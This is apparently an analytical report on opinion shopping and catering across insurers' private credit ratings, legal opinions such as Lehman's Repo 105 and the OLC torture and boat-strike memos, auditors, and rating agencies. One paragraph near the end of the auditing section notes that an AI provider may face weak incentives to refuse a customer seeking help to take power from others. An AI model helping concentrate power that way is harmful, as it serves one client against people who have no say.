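The share of life insurers' bonds with private ratings grew from about 5% at the end of 2020 to 10.4% at the end of 2024, according to *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026). The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) cites an SEC estimate that small and mid-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use. The Bank for International Settlements warned in *The transformation of the life insurance Industry* (2025) that growing dependence on private or internal ratings "could obscure the true risk of complex assets".

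The most quoted figure comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates state regulators and has an office that rates some securities. In a 2024 report, its analysts looked at 109 securities that had moved from the office's ratings to private ones. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that nearly all the private ratings were higher, by 2.74 notches on average. The gap was 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones.

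In May 2025 the NAIC (2025) took the report off its website for "further editorial work to clarify the analysis presented", saying that readers could misconstrue the information. Fitch had already used the figures in a report critical of smaller agencies. KBRA, one of those agencies and a competitor of Fitch in private ratings, objected that the 109 securities were a tiny part of the 8,152 privately rated securities that insurers held. Fitch answered that it had also relied on 2022 studies with similar conclusions, and that it would update its analysis if the NAIC provided new information.

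Selection is a bigger weakness of this sample than its size. An insurer has little reason to replace an official rating with a private one unless the private one is better, so these 109 securities are probably the cases where shopping produced a higher rating. Suppose that the NAIC's office and the private agencies were equally strict, that each made independent errors of one notch, and that securities moved only when the private rating was higher. The average gap among those that moved would still be about 1.1 notches. Larger errors, insurers trying several agencies, or real leniency could explain the other 1.6 of the observed 2.74 notches. The full gap therefore can't be taken as the typical inflation of a private rating.

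Several studies from 2026 use much broader data. In one, Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds that the same company issued in the same quarter. After adjusting for differences in the bonds' terms, they found that privately rated bonds had capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower than publicly rated ones. This is a large difference, since the entire charge for a BBB bond before 2021 was 1.26%. Charges also fell when an existing bond moved from a public to a private rating. Yet privately rated bonds paid about 0.95 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds in the same rating category, which suggests that buyers saw them as riskier.

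Two studies, by Gschossmann and colleagues and by Drexler and Polacek, found that the insurers whose charges rose most under the 2021 reform increased their use of private ratings more than others did. Insurers say they use private ratings to protect confidential information, but that alone would not explain why the reform affected their use. The increase included publicly sold bonds with private ratings but not privately sold bonds with public ratings, so the insurers seem to have wanted the private rating itself.

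Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School (2026) found that privately rated bonds were twice as likely to become impaired as publicly rated bonds with the same rating, yet agencies downgraded the privately rated bonds less often, according to Institutional Investor. KBRA replied that the strongest evidence pointed only to "pockets of regulatory sensitivity", as quoted in the trade publication Private Equity Wire. Some agencies also argue that they use consistent frameworks for private and public ratings.

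Drexler and Polacek give the most careful estimate of the gap. They examined about 86,000 bonds that life insurers bought between 2020 and 2025, of which about 10,000 had private ratings. Given the same rating and similar terms, the privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more over the risk-free rate, about what a publicly rated bond would pay if its rating were three notches lower. Part of this premium compensates investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell, which a credit rating is not supposed to measure. Drexler and Polacek therefore also compared default rates. The privately rated bonds defaulted more often by 0.5 percentage points, equivalent to one notch of inflation. The difference was 1.3 points, or three notches, among the more highly rated bonds, and there was no difference among the riskier ones. These estimates depend on only 64 defaults among the privately rated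 bonds, so they could change a good deal in a recession.

None of this shows that insurers are close to failing. *Private Credit and Insurance Regulation* (2026) found that life insurers with more private debt did not have a higher estimated risk of insolvency, and if anything had a lower one. But it measured the insurers' overall finances, so its finding doesn't rule out inflated ratings on the bonds they hold.

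Drexler and Polacek also found that once they accounted for a bond's yield, knowing that its rating was private barely improved their prediction of default. Buyers had already priced in the extra risk, but the capital rules still treated a private A rating the same as a public one. In August 2024 the NAIC gave its own office the power to challenge ratings it considers unreasonable, but according to KBRA's *Private Credit*, the planned January 2026 start was delayed.

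## Do clients find lawyers who will approve what others would not?

Some clients do, but nobody has measured how many. Legal advice is confidential, so researchers can't count it the way they count published audit opinions or bond ratings. They rely on documented cases, most of which came to light through a bankruptcy, a leak or an official investigation.

These cases probably over-represent refusals that failed to stop the client. When a lawyer says no and the client drops the plan, outsiders rarely hear about the plan or the refusal. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the part of the US Justice Department that advises the president and federal agencies on the law, deliberately keeps some of its refusals secret. David Barron, then its acting head, argued in *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010) that officials would hesitate to ask for early advice if the office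 routinely published its views on plans of doubtful legality.

A favourable legal opinion can be valuable even if it is wrong, because it can allow a deal to close and reduce the cost of losing a dispute. If a taxpayer saves $2 million through a scheme that the tax authority later rejects, the taxpayer owes the $2 million plus interest, and US law can add a penalty of 20%, or 40% in the worst cases. If a court accepts a lawyer's opinion as evidence that the taxpayer acted in good faith, the taxpayer may avoid the penalty, which would be $400,000 or $800,000.

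A favourable legal opinion can protect a government official from prosecution. *Golden Shields*, by Wendel, quotes Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, who wrote that the department's approval of an action "effectively guarantees immunity from prosecution by a later administration".

### Lehman's English opinion

Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, wanted to look less indebted at the end of each quarter. It used repos, in which a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back soon afterwards. A repo is in effect a loan, and banks normally record it as one. But in a version called Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash. It argued that, under US accounting rules, the extra $5 meant it had given up control of the bonds and could record a sale. It used the cash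 to pay off other debts, which made it look smaller and safer until it bought the bonds back.

The accounting rules also required the transfer to be a sale in law, which in practice meant getting a lawyer's opinion. Lehman acknowledged in its internal policy that it generally could not get such an opinion under US law. According to the ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says*, the bankruptcy examiner, Anton Valukas, reported that Lehman could not find a US law firm to provide one. Lehman relied instead on an opinion that the London firm Linklaters had written for Lehman's European operations.

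Linklaters' *Repurchase Transactions under a Global Master Repurchase Agreement* (2006) concludes that English law treats the transfer as a sale because the seller keeps no property right in the original bonds. Under the standard contract, the buyer has to return equivalent bonds, not necessarily the ones it received. Linklaters limited its opinion to English law and assumed that no foreign law would affect the answer. It wrote the opinion for the benefit of Lehman's London subsidiary alone, though it let Lehman show a copy to its auditors.

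Lehman's US companies then sent bonds to the London subsidiary so it could do the transactions for them. At the end of the second quarter of 2008, Repo 105 and a similar arrangement for shares had removed $50.4 billion from Lehman's balance sheet. Lehman reported net assets of 12.1 times its equity, but the figure would have been 13.9 without these transactions. Its auditor treated a change of 0.1 as material in its working papers. Edward Grieb, a former financial controller, knew that Lehman could not get a US opinion and that US bonds were going to London, but told Valukas that he "never linked the issues" in his head.

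The ABA Journal also gives the lawyers' defence that nobody suggested Linklaters had acted in conflict with UK law. The American and English lawyers may each have been right about their own law. Valukas's main criticism was that Lehman hid the practice from investors. A client can thus get a more favourable answer without any lawyer lowering a standard, by asking about a different country's law and then using the answer for something the lawyers did not address.

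### Tax opinions in bulk

Around 2000, wealthy Americans could buy a favourable tax opinion without searching for one. Accounting and law firms sold them tax shelters, which were transactions designed to produce a tax loss without a matching real loss. The firms usually included an opinion that the shelter would "more likely than not" survive a challenge, meaning the writer put its chances above 50%.

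The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* examines four tax shelters sold by the accounting firm KPMG. The shelters cost the US Treasury at least $1.4 billion and earned KPMG $124 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Urges Crackdown on Tax Shelter Abuse*. Many buyers also received a second opinion from Brown & Wood, a law firm that was working with KPMG on the shelters. Its letters looked independent but repeated much of KPMG's wording.

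KPMG told the subcommittee that the law was ambiguous, that its sophisticated clients had their own lawyers, and that it had warned them of the uncertainty. It also said its internal reviews were rigorous and independent. Parts of this are plausible, since tax law is often unclear and an honest adviser can misjudge whether a shelter would survive a legal challenge. But KPMG earned its fees by selling the shelters, so it had a strong reason to put the odds of survival above 50%. In 2005 it admitted criminal wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million.

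The law firm Jenkens & Gilchrist admitted to developing and marketing fraudulent tax shelters and issuing fraudulent opinion letters, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *U.S. Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement with Jenkens & Gilchrist*. Taxgirl's *A Texas Style Meltdown* (2007) reports that the shelters had about 1,400 buyers. The firm shrank from 605 lawyers in 2001 to 208 in February 2007. The next month, the US Internal Revenue Service (2007) announced a $76 million penalty and noted that the firm was closing after 56 years.

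These opinions are closer to catering than to opinion shopping, because the firms that sold the shelters had already arranged for them to be favourable. Taxpayers could buy one even if their own lawyer had doubts, but they did not need to have asked a lawyer first.

### The lawyers who bind the US government

When the client is the president, the most valuable opinion usually comes from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). *Best Practices for OLC Opinions* (2005) describes the office's opinions as controlling on questions of law within the executive branch, "subject to the President's authority under the Constitution". If two agencies disagree about the law, the office asks each for a memorandum and then decides. An agency that dislikes the answer can't simply take another lawyer's advice, but the president can, and can also choose who leads the office.

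In his 2010 memo, Barron told the office's lawyers to give their best understanding of the law and "not simply an advocate's defense" of what the administration wanted. He thought this especially important because many of the questions never reach a court, so the office's answer can be final. At least two deputies review each draft opinion. But Barron also said the office should help the president pursue lawful objectives and suggest a lawful alternative when it finds a plan unlawful.

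*The Law Presidents Make* (Renan, 2017) argues that legal review inside the executive branch has never been an outside check on presidents, because presidents design it to serve their own needs. After Watergate, the Carter administration tried to rebuild public trust by giving weight to formal opinions from a fairly detached Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). It gave up some control over individual decisions to gain credibility overall. Later presidents wanted more of that control back, so they relied increasingly on informal advice from lawyers across the government. OLC usually took part in these discussions but no longer decided the outcome.

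The office does sometimes stop a president. An earlier programme had protected some immigrants from deportation because they arrived as children. In 2014 the office told Barack Obama's administration that it could not lawfully protect their parents too, and Obama left the parents out of his plan. Renan asks whether such compliance shows that the law constrained the president or only that complying suited him politically, a question the public record rarely settles.

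### The interrogation memos

In 2002 the CIA wanted to use harsh methods, including waterboarding, on a prisoner it believed was a senior member of al-Qaeda. Waterboarding makes a person feel that they are drowning. US law made torture abroad a crime, so the agency asked the Justice Department to promise in advance not to prosecute its officers. Michael Chertoff, the head of the department's Criminal Division, declined.

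OLC provided legal opinions that were almost as useful. On August 1, 2002, its head, Jay Bybee, signed a memo, largely drafted by John Yoo, that defined torture very narrowly. Physical pain counted as torture only if it matched the pain of an injury serious enough to involve "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". The memo also argued that the ban on torture could not constitutionally limit interrogations that the president ordered as commander in chief. A second memo of the same day approved the specific methods. The office did not consult the State Department's lawyers, although the law implemented a treaty and the office usually sought their views on treaties.

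Goldsmith became head of the office in 2003 and withdrew the first memo in June 2004, after it had leaked. Nineteen former OLC lawyers responded to what Johnsen (2007) calls the "Torture Opinion" by publishing ten principles for the office. The replacement opinion of December 2004 rejected much of the old reasoning, but a footnote left the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees in place. In May 2005 Steven Bradbury, then running the office, signed new opinions approving the CIA's methods, including waterboarding. That month he also signed the best-practices memo that praised the office's reputation for "candid, independent, and principled advice".

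The Obama administration repudiated the remaining opinions in 2009. But the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute officers who had relied on them in good faith, so the opinions still protected those officers.

Yoo and Bybee's defenders point out that they were writing less than a year after the September 11 attacks, amid fear of another, and that the law banned "severe" pain without defining it. The department's ethics office found that the two had committed professional misconduct, but a senior official overruled it in 2010 and called their work poor judgement. The CIA's route also doesn't prove opinion shopping in the strict sense, because the two responses were different in kind, even if the difference mattered little to officers who wanted protection. Chertoff had refused to promise not to prosecute, while OLC gave an opinion on what the law meant.

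### Libya and the president's choice of lawyers

Competent lawyers openly disagreed over Obama's decision on Libya. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end US involvement in "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves it. US forces began bombing Libya in March 2011, and the 60 days ran out in May. Caroline Krass, the acting head of OLC, and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, thought the continuing air operations were hostilities. Robert Bauer, the White House counsel, and Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, thought they were not.

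Obama sided with Bauer and Koh and continued the operation. The White House had asked the lawyers for their views instead of asking OLC for a formal, controlling opinion, so Obama could choose among those views without formally overruling the office.

Koh defended the decision before the Senate. He noted that the law does not define "hostilities" and that by then US forces were mostly supporting their allies, with no troops fighting on the ground, no American casualties and little risk of escalation. A president is also responsible for carrying out the law and may choose among reasonable readings of it. On this view, Obama chose between conflicting advice as any client does. The weakness of this defence is that the lawyers whose answer he preferred did not normally make the final decision on such questions, and he heard all the answers before deciding whose would count.

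### The boat strikes of 2025 and 2026

On September 2, 2025, the Trump administration began attacking boats that it said were smuggling drugs. By mid-November it had killed at least 80 people in 20 strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, according to The Independent. Many legal experts called the killings murder, because the people on board were suspected of a crime and were not fighting a war. The administration relied on a secret opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. The Intercept (2025) reported, citing three government officials, that OLC intended the opinion to shield service members from prosecution, and that senior military and civilian lawyers were questioning whether the strikes were legal.

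One of these was reportedly Paul Meagher, the senior lawyer at Southern Command, the US military headquarters for the region. NBC News reported that he raised concerns in August, before the first strike. The Independent noted that such operations usually go ahead on the advice of the lawyer in that post, although higher officials can overrule it. According to Raw Story's summary of the NBC report, six sources said OLC officials overruled his advice.

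James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, told an audience he sensed that the administration had asked OLC to "override" the advice of military lawyers, which would be close to opinion shopping (quoted in Defense One, 2025). But according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes*, the administration sought the opinion in July, a month before Meagher is said to have objected. If so, Meagher's objection did not prompt the request. The administration may have been responding to earlier doubts from other lawyers, or it may have gone to OLC because the government takes difficult questions there.

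The administration disputes this account. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that lawyers there or at Southern Command had raised legal objections, according to Particle.news' *DOJ Overruled SOUTHCOM JAG on Boat Strike Legality as Pentagon Denies Objections*. Charles Young, a nominee for the Army's top civilian legal post, told senators that lawyers from several departments and the CIA had worked out the justification together. He said military lawyers serving the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff took part, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*.

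If that is right, the opinion had broader support than the 2002 memos. But the administration had also changed who was available to object, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismissed the top lawyers of the military services in February 2025. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law adds that an executive order requires military lawyers to follow OLC's opinion. A client that can remove lawyers who might refuse and require the rest to follow one opinion may never need to look for a second lawyer.

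Outsiders cannot judge the quality of that answer while the opinion remains secret. Just Security notes that earlier administrations published comparable analyses for Syria and Libya fairly soon. In November 2026 President Trump moved to nominate T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, as a judge. Raw Story's *Secret DOJ memos threaten to turn Trump’s court pick into a ‘self-own’* (2026) suggested that senators could use the nomination to demand the memos.

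The office has released some of its other work. Maurer (2026), in *This OLC Opinion Is ‘Bullshit’*, criticises an opinion of December 23, 2025 on another proposed military operation as the kind lawyers produce when they are motivated to "get to yes". The Washington Post, quoted in Political Wire's *Small Justice Office Approves Trump’s Power Grabs* (2026), reported in October that OLC had approved some of the administration's most contested actions, and that courts later struck some of them down. Losing in court is weak evidence of bad faith, because every administration loses some cases. But court review is at least a check on the lawyers' answer, and courts never review most questions about military force.

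Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department’s Golden Shield* quotes a report that Trump had sidelined OLC for most of 2025. This fits Renan's argument that presidents use formal legal review when it serves them. The boat strikes exposed service members to possible murder charges, and OLC could offer them protection that a White House lawyer could not.

### When lawyers refuse together

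A president can usually replace one reluctant lawyer, but replacing many at once is harder. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to approve part of a secret surveillance programme that George W. Bush had authorised after September 11. Goldsmith had concluded that collecting bulk data about Americans' emails had no adequate legal basis. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, was acting in his place. Two White House officials went to Ashcroft's bedside to ask for his approval, and he refused too.

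Within a day of the refusal, Bush renewed the programme with the signature of his White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, in place of the attorney general's. But Comey, Goldsmith, the FBI director Robert Mueller and other officials prepared to resign, and Bush agreed to change the programme. The government stopped the disputed collection for a few months, then resumed it in July under an order from a judge on the secret court that oversees surveillance.

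After Donald Trump lost the 2020 presidential election, he looked for lawyers who would help him overturn the result. A large law firm withdrew from his campaign's main lawsuit in Pennsylvania, and so did the lawyers who replaced it. Rudy Giuliani then took over, and a judge dismissed the case four days later. John Eastman, a law professor, argued that Vice President Mike Pence could reject some states' votes or delay counting them. Pence's own counsel disagreed, and in January 2021 Pence refused to do either. Trump could not get around that refusal by finding another adviser, because Pence, as vice president, presided over the count.

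Trump also wanted the Justice Department's support. Jeffrey Clark, who led its environmental division and was acting head of its civil division, drafted a letter to Georgia officials. It claimed that the department had found significant concerns about the election and urged them to call the state legislature into session. The acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, and his deputy, Richard Donoghue, refused to sign because the claim was false. Trump considered giving Rosen's job to Clark, who would have sent the letter.

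On January 3, Trump met the three of them and several other lawyers in the Oval Office. Donoghue warned that the department's senior officials had agreed to resign if Clark took over. Steven Engel, the head of OLC, said he would resign too. Engel later testified that he had told Trump people would think the president had gone through two attorneys general in two weeks to find someone who would sign. After about three hours, Trump decided to keep Rosen.

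The officials had agreed on their response before Trump acted, and their resignations would have destroyed much of the letter's value. Trump needed the public to believe that the Justice Department had found serious problems, which would have been difficult after most of its leaders had resigned in protest.

The defence in this case is that a president may consult any lawyer and dismiss an attorney general. The Supreme Court largely accepted this in 2024, when it held that Trump was immune from prosecution for his discussions with Justice Department officials, including the threat to replace Rosen. The ruling was about immunity and did not make the claim in Clark's letter true.

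In February 2025, resignations failed to stop the Justice Department from seeking to drop corruption charges against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York. Danielle Sassoon, the acting US attorney in Manhattan, resigned after the department's leaders ordered prosecutors to drop the case. She accused the department of trading the charges for Adams's help with immigration enforcement, which the department and Adams denied. The department moved the case to Washington, where more prosecutors resigned. At least seven had left by the time Edward Sullivan, one of the remaining lawyers, agreed to sign the motion to dismiss, reportedly to spare his colleagues.

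Department leaders argued that deciding whether to prosecute was their job and that the case was interfering with Adams's work as mayor. They needed only one more signature to file their request with the court, and the resignations did not make that signature count for less. But the judge dismissed the charges permanently, although the department had asked to be able to bring them back, so it could not use the threat of new charges to control Adams.

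According to KRDO, the military's guidance for officers who doubt the legality of the boat strikes is to consider requesting retirement if they conclude that an order is illegal. An officer who retires avoids taking part, but also frees the post for someone who will carry out the order.

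## Do professionals who refuse lose business, and do they give way?

Unlike the lawyers who resigned rather than sign, most professionals who refuse risk only a client's future fees, but they face that choice with every client. If refusing loses them business, they have a constant incentive to give clients the answers they want.

Vehicle emissions tests give the clearest measure of the business lost by refusing. In several US states, private garages test cars for pollution and the state records the results, so researchers can see where drivers go after failing. Thomas Hubbard (2002) found that California drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them. Bennett and co-authors (2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors passed cars more often and were more likely to lose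 the customers they failed. Because a pollution limit is a fixed number, extra passes are harder to explain as honest disagreement than generous accounting estimates are.

### Clients who were never criticised

Ettredge and colleagues found that auditors, too, lose clients after giving them adverse opinions on internal controls. Cowle and Rowe (2022), in *Don't Make Me Look Bad*, asked whether such opinions also put off companies that the auditor had never criticised.

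The study used data on 885 US audit offices from 2004 to 2016 and excluded from its growth figures any client that received an adverse opinion and then switched auditors. If an office had 20 clients, criticised one and lost it, the study measured the office's growth from 19. Any remaining shortfall in growth had to come from other companies leaving or staying away.

The estimates changed between Cowle and Rowe's 2019 draft and the published article, whose figures appear in Colorado State University's *Auditors' leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*:

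| Version | Lower growth in clients | Lower growth in fees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 draft, for each adverse opinion | 2.2% | 6.1% |
| 2019 draft, for offices with at least one | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Published version | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The loss of clients stayed between 2% and 3%, while the loss of fees shrank, so the client figure is safer to rely on. The loss is small, because the average office had 13 clients. At 2.2% per opinion, it would have one fewer client for every three or four adverse opinions, not counting any criticised clients that left.

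Most of the shortfall came from prospective clients choosing another auditor. It was larger when the criticised company was big, because other companies were more likely to hear about its troubles. In the draft, the effect on client growth fell to 0.8% in the second year and disappeared by the third. The published version adds that offices recovered some of their growth when they issued fewer adverse opinions.

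The results were similar when Cowle and Rowe excluded auditors' resignations and when they compared each office with itself over time, which makes it less likely that strict offices were losing business by dropping risky clients. The remaining clients were less likely to have misstated their accounts, which suggests that the companies that stayed away were the riskier ones. The lower legal risk may have made up for part of the strict offices' lost fees.

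Auditors seem to know about the penalty. Rowe told CFO Dive, a trade publication, that practitioners had often noticed it before seeing the research. Adverse opinions fell from about 16% of internal control opinions soon after the requirement began to about 5% in 2018. Cowle and Rowe suggest this may be partly because companies avoid strict auditors. But companies also had more than a decade to repair their controls, so the fall alone is not good evidence that auditors cater to clients.

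### The partners who sign

Partners who sign adverse opinions can lose work even if their firm keeps the client. *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?* (Bakke, Cowle and colleagues, 2025) found that audit firms were more likely to reassign these partners the following year. Their new sets of clients paid less and were less prestigious, and the difference lasted at least three years.

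Ho, in *Study Finds Negative Impact on Audit Partners who Give Adverse Internal Control Opinions*, describes a 2023 draft study of opinions filed from 2017 to 2020. Clients of a partner who had issued an adverse opinion were about 4.4% more likely to get a new partner within a year. Total fees from that partner's public clients grew 14.7% less, or about $481,000 for an average portfolio of $3.27 million. These partners picked up more clients that did not need an opinion on their controls, but the extra fees did not make up for those they lost elsewhere. A partner's pay tends to rise with the size of the portfolio, according to CFO Dive, so these partners probably lost income too.

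A firm might reassign a partner for defensible reasons, such as a breakdown in relations with the client. Partners with adverse opinions might also have more troubled clients, but Bakke and colleagues found no penalty for partners who took over a troubled client and repeated their predecessor's adverse opinion. Those partners had not been the first to criticise the client. The penalty was larger when the criticised client was important to the local office and when the firm was outside the Big 4, where losing one client probably hurts more.

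In *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners*, Bakke and Rowe (2026) recommend that firms protect partners who issue warranted adverse opinions. Otherwise a firm can teach its partners to be lenient without telling them to approve anything.

An auditor may also give way for reasons unrelated to money. *The Unintended Consequences of Material Weakness Reporting on Auditors' Acceptance of Aggressive Client Reporting* (Bauer, Bucaro and Estep, 2020) reports an experiment in which auditors accepted more aggressive accounting from a client after reporting a weakness in its controls. The researchers had predicted this from psychological licensing, the theory that people who have just done the right thing feel freer to do something questionable. If auditors behave this way on real audits, a count of adverse opinions will overstate how strict they are.

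### Telling catering from shopping

Losing a client gives a professional a motive to cater to clients, but it does not show that anyone did. The most detailed evidence on whether professionals cater comes from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools bonds or loans, often including tranches of other securities, and sells its own tranches to investors. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) quotes a former Moody's manager, Eric Kolchinsky, who told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he had managed to refuse just one particularly questionable CDO. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Another former manager, Gary Witt, said that banks threatened to drop an agency to gain leverage over it.

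Griffin and colleagues reasoned that if issuers shop among agencies that keep to their standards, tranches with one AAA rating should do worse than those with two. If agencies instead cater to issuers by bending their standards to match each other, a second AAA should add little information.

They examined 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. Investors evidently trusted the second rating, since they accepted interest about 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points lower on deals rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P. This saved the issuer around $1.5 million on an average deal, three times the typical rating fee. Yet the deals with both ratings did worse. After controls for collateral type, year of issue and the interest rate investors demanded, deals with only one of the ratings had about 0.37 times the odds of an "event of default" that deals with both had. An event of default is a breach of the deal's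 conditions, such as a missed interest payment or a failed test of whether income covered interest.

Benmelech and Dlugosz had found the opposite, that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded. But they studied the securities inside CDOs rather than the CDOs themselves, and their data stopped in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades. The newer result has weaknesses too. Only 11% of the deals had a single rating, and issuers may have sought two ratings for their more doubtful deals. Deals rated only by Moody's also fared no better in its later downgrades than deals rated by both Moody's and S&P.

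The stronger test uses 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues could see both agencies' assumptions. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how correlated those defaults would be differed by 57%. These estimates determine how much of a deal can be rated AAA under an agency's model. In the wider sample, however, among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA ratings to 96% by value.

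The agencies had closed the gap between their models' results by adjusting them. Suppose S&P's model allowed 70% of a deal to be AAA and Moody's allowed 80%. S&P would typically add about 7 percentage points because of the gap. When S&P's model allowed 10 points more than Moody's, Moody's added about 3.5. An issuer that wanted both ratings had little reason to hire an agency that would rate only 70% of the deal AAA, so the stricter agency had to raise its figure or risk losing the deal.

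A deal with an S&P adjustment one standard deviation larger had 93% higher odds of a worse downgrade by S&P later. For Moody's, the increase was between 32% and 42%. Deals with large adjustments should not have done worse if the adjustments had an honest reason, such as a skilled manager whom the model ignores. Where S&P had initially seen more risk than Moody's, it later downgraded the deal further than Moody's did. Each agency seems to have returned to its original doubts once the business was no longer at stake.

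Griffin and colleagues could not rule out every other explanation. S&P's figures moved towards Moody's even when S&P's own model was more generous, which competitive pressure alone would not produce. The team suggests that banks usually designed deals to fit Moody's model. Still, the later downgrades are hard to explain if the agencies were only adding useful information.

### When a competitor grows

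Fitch's growth offers a test of whether established rating agencies become more lenient when clients can go elsewhere. Over about a decade from the mid-1990s, Fitch's share of US corporate bond ratings rose from around 10% to about a third, faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that ratings from Moody's and S&P rose as Fitch gained market share. Those ratings also became worse at predicting default, which suggests that companies had not simply become safer.

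Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, disagree with Becker and Milbourn. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have grown most in industries that would have had higher ratings anyway. This is a serious objection because Becker and Milbourn's test depends on comparing industries.

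The evidence from government bonds is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that from 2000 to 2016 Moody's and S&P gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS appears to have been lenient, so a lenient competitor does not always make the others more lenient.

### How S&P tried to win back business

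S&P's exclusion from part of the commercial mortgage market is a cleaner test of whether losing business makes a firm give way, because the loss was sudden. In July 2011, after questions from investors, S&P found inconsistencies in its method for rating "fusion" securities, which combine large and small commercial mortgages. It withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion deal just before completion. The deal stalled for weeks, and issuers did not hire S&P for another fusion deal for more than a year. They were not punishing S&P for strictness, since the method it had used was more generous to issuers than the one it had disclosed.

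In September 2012 S&P published new criteria, which some market participants considered lenient, and within weeks it had a fusion deal to rate. Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, compared S&P's ratings with those that Moody's and Fitch gave the same tranches. From 2008 until the July 2011 mistake, S&P never disagreed with them on a fusion tranche. Afterwards its ratings averaged about a tenth of a notch higher than theirs, or a fifth to a quarter of a notch higher excluding tranches that every agency rated AAA.

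S&P was more generous only in large deals and with issuers that had a large share of the market. Its ratings of other commercial mortgage securities did not change relative to its rivals'. Both patterns suggest that it was trying to win back customers in the market it had lost. S&P regained some of its market share, though Baghai and Becker note that lower fees or other contract terms might also have helped.

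The SEC (2015) accused S&P of "loosening its rating criteria to obtain business" and hiding the changes from investors. S&P agreed to pay more than $58 million and to stop rating these securities for a year. It admitted some facts about its 2011 ratings but neither admitted nor denied the findings about its return to the market.

Moody's experience was closer to a penalty for refusing. According to Financial Advisor's *Ratings Shopping Imperiled by Move Against S&P*, banks began dropping Moody's ratings from commercial mortgage deals after the agency demanded more protection for investors against increasingly risky loans.

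### When strictness pays

Lenient auditors can lose business too. Cowle and Rowe cite research showing that audit offices lose local market share after a client has to correct its published accounts. Their own results suggest that companies with sound accounts are less inclined to avoid a strict office. A firm may reasonably accept losing 2% or 3% of its clients to protect its good name.

Becker and Milbourn's 2009 draft sets out the economic theory behind this choice. In simplified form, a professional does better to refuse when

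F < p × V

where F is the profit it loses by refusing, p is the chance that a lenient opinion would later come to light, and V is the future profit it would lose if that happened. If refusing costs $1 million and the chance of exposure is 5%, the professional's reputation must be worth more than $20 million for refusal to pay.

Competition can make a firm more or less likely to give way. It makes it easier for a refused client to leave, which raises F, and it reduces future profits, which lowers V. But it can also raise V, because customers can abandon a disgraced firm only if they have an alternative. The outcome depends largely on which customers can leave. Bond issuers choose the rating agency, and they may be happy with one that investors no longer trust.

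Competition has improved quality in some markets where the users of an opinion have more influence. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurers' credit ratings, which mainly serve people buying insurance. These ratings became more informative after S&P challenged the dominant agency, A.M. Best. Becker and Milbourn also cite evidence that competition made stock analysts less biased. Investors pay analysts indirectly, and a forecast of this year's profit proves right or wrong within months, whereas a bond may take ten years or more to mature.

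Regulators can also make professionals less likely to give way. Guo found in *Audit quality following regulatory enforcement against audit firms' exam cheating scandals* that the auditors involved issued more adverse internal control opinions after regulators acted against them. The study of government bond ratings found that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

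Conditions seem unfavourable to strictness when a customer privately asks an AI provider for help taking power away from other people. The customer chooses the provider, the people who would lose power usually have no say, and a secret surveillance programme may not come to light for years. A provider has more to gain from refusing when the request is likely to become public and its other customers would object.

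## Did rotation, or taking the choice away from the client, stop the shopping?

Professionals cater to clients largely because clients can go elsewhere. Lawmakers have tried four rules that limit this freedom. Under partner rotation, the partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after some years, but the firm stays. Under firm rotation, the client must replace the whole firm after some years. A retention rule forbids the client to change firms for a fixed period. Under an assignment rule, a regulator picks the firm.

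A company that shops for opinions wants to leave a strict auditor, find a lenient one and then keep it. Each rule blocks only part of this:

| Rule | What the client can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Partner rotation | Keep the same partner indefinitely | Choose the firm, and press it to replace a strict partner early |
| Firm rotation | Keep the same firm indefinitely | Leave early, and choose the next firm |
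| Retention | Dismiss the firm during the fixed period | Choose the firm at the start, and reward or drop it at the end |
| Assignment | Choose the firm | Choose again once the assignment ends |

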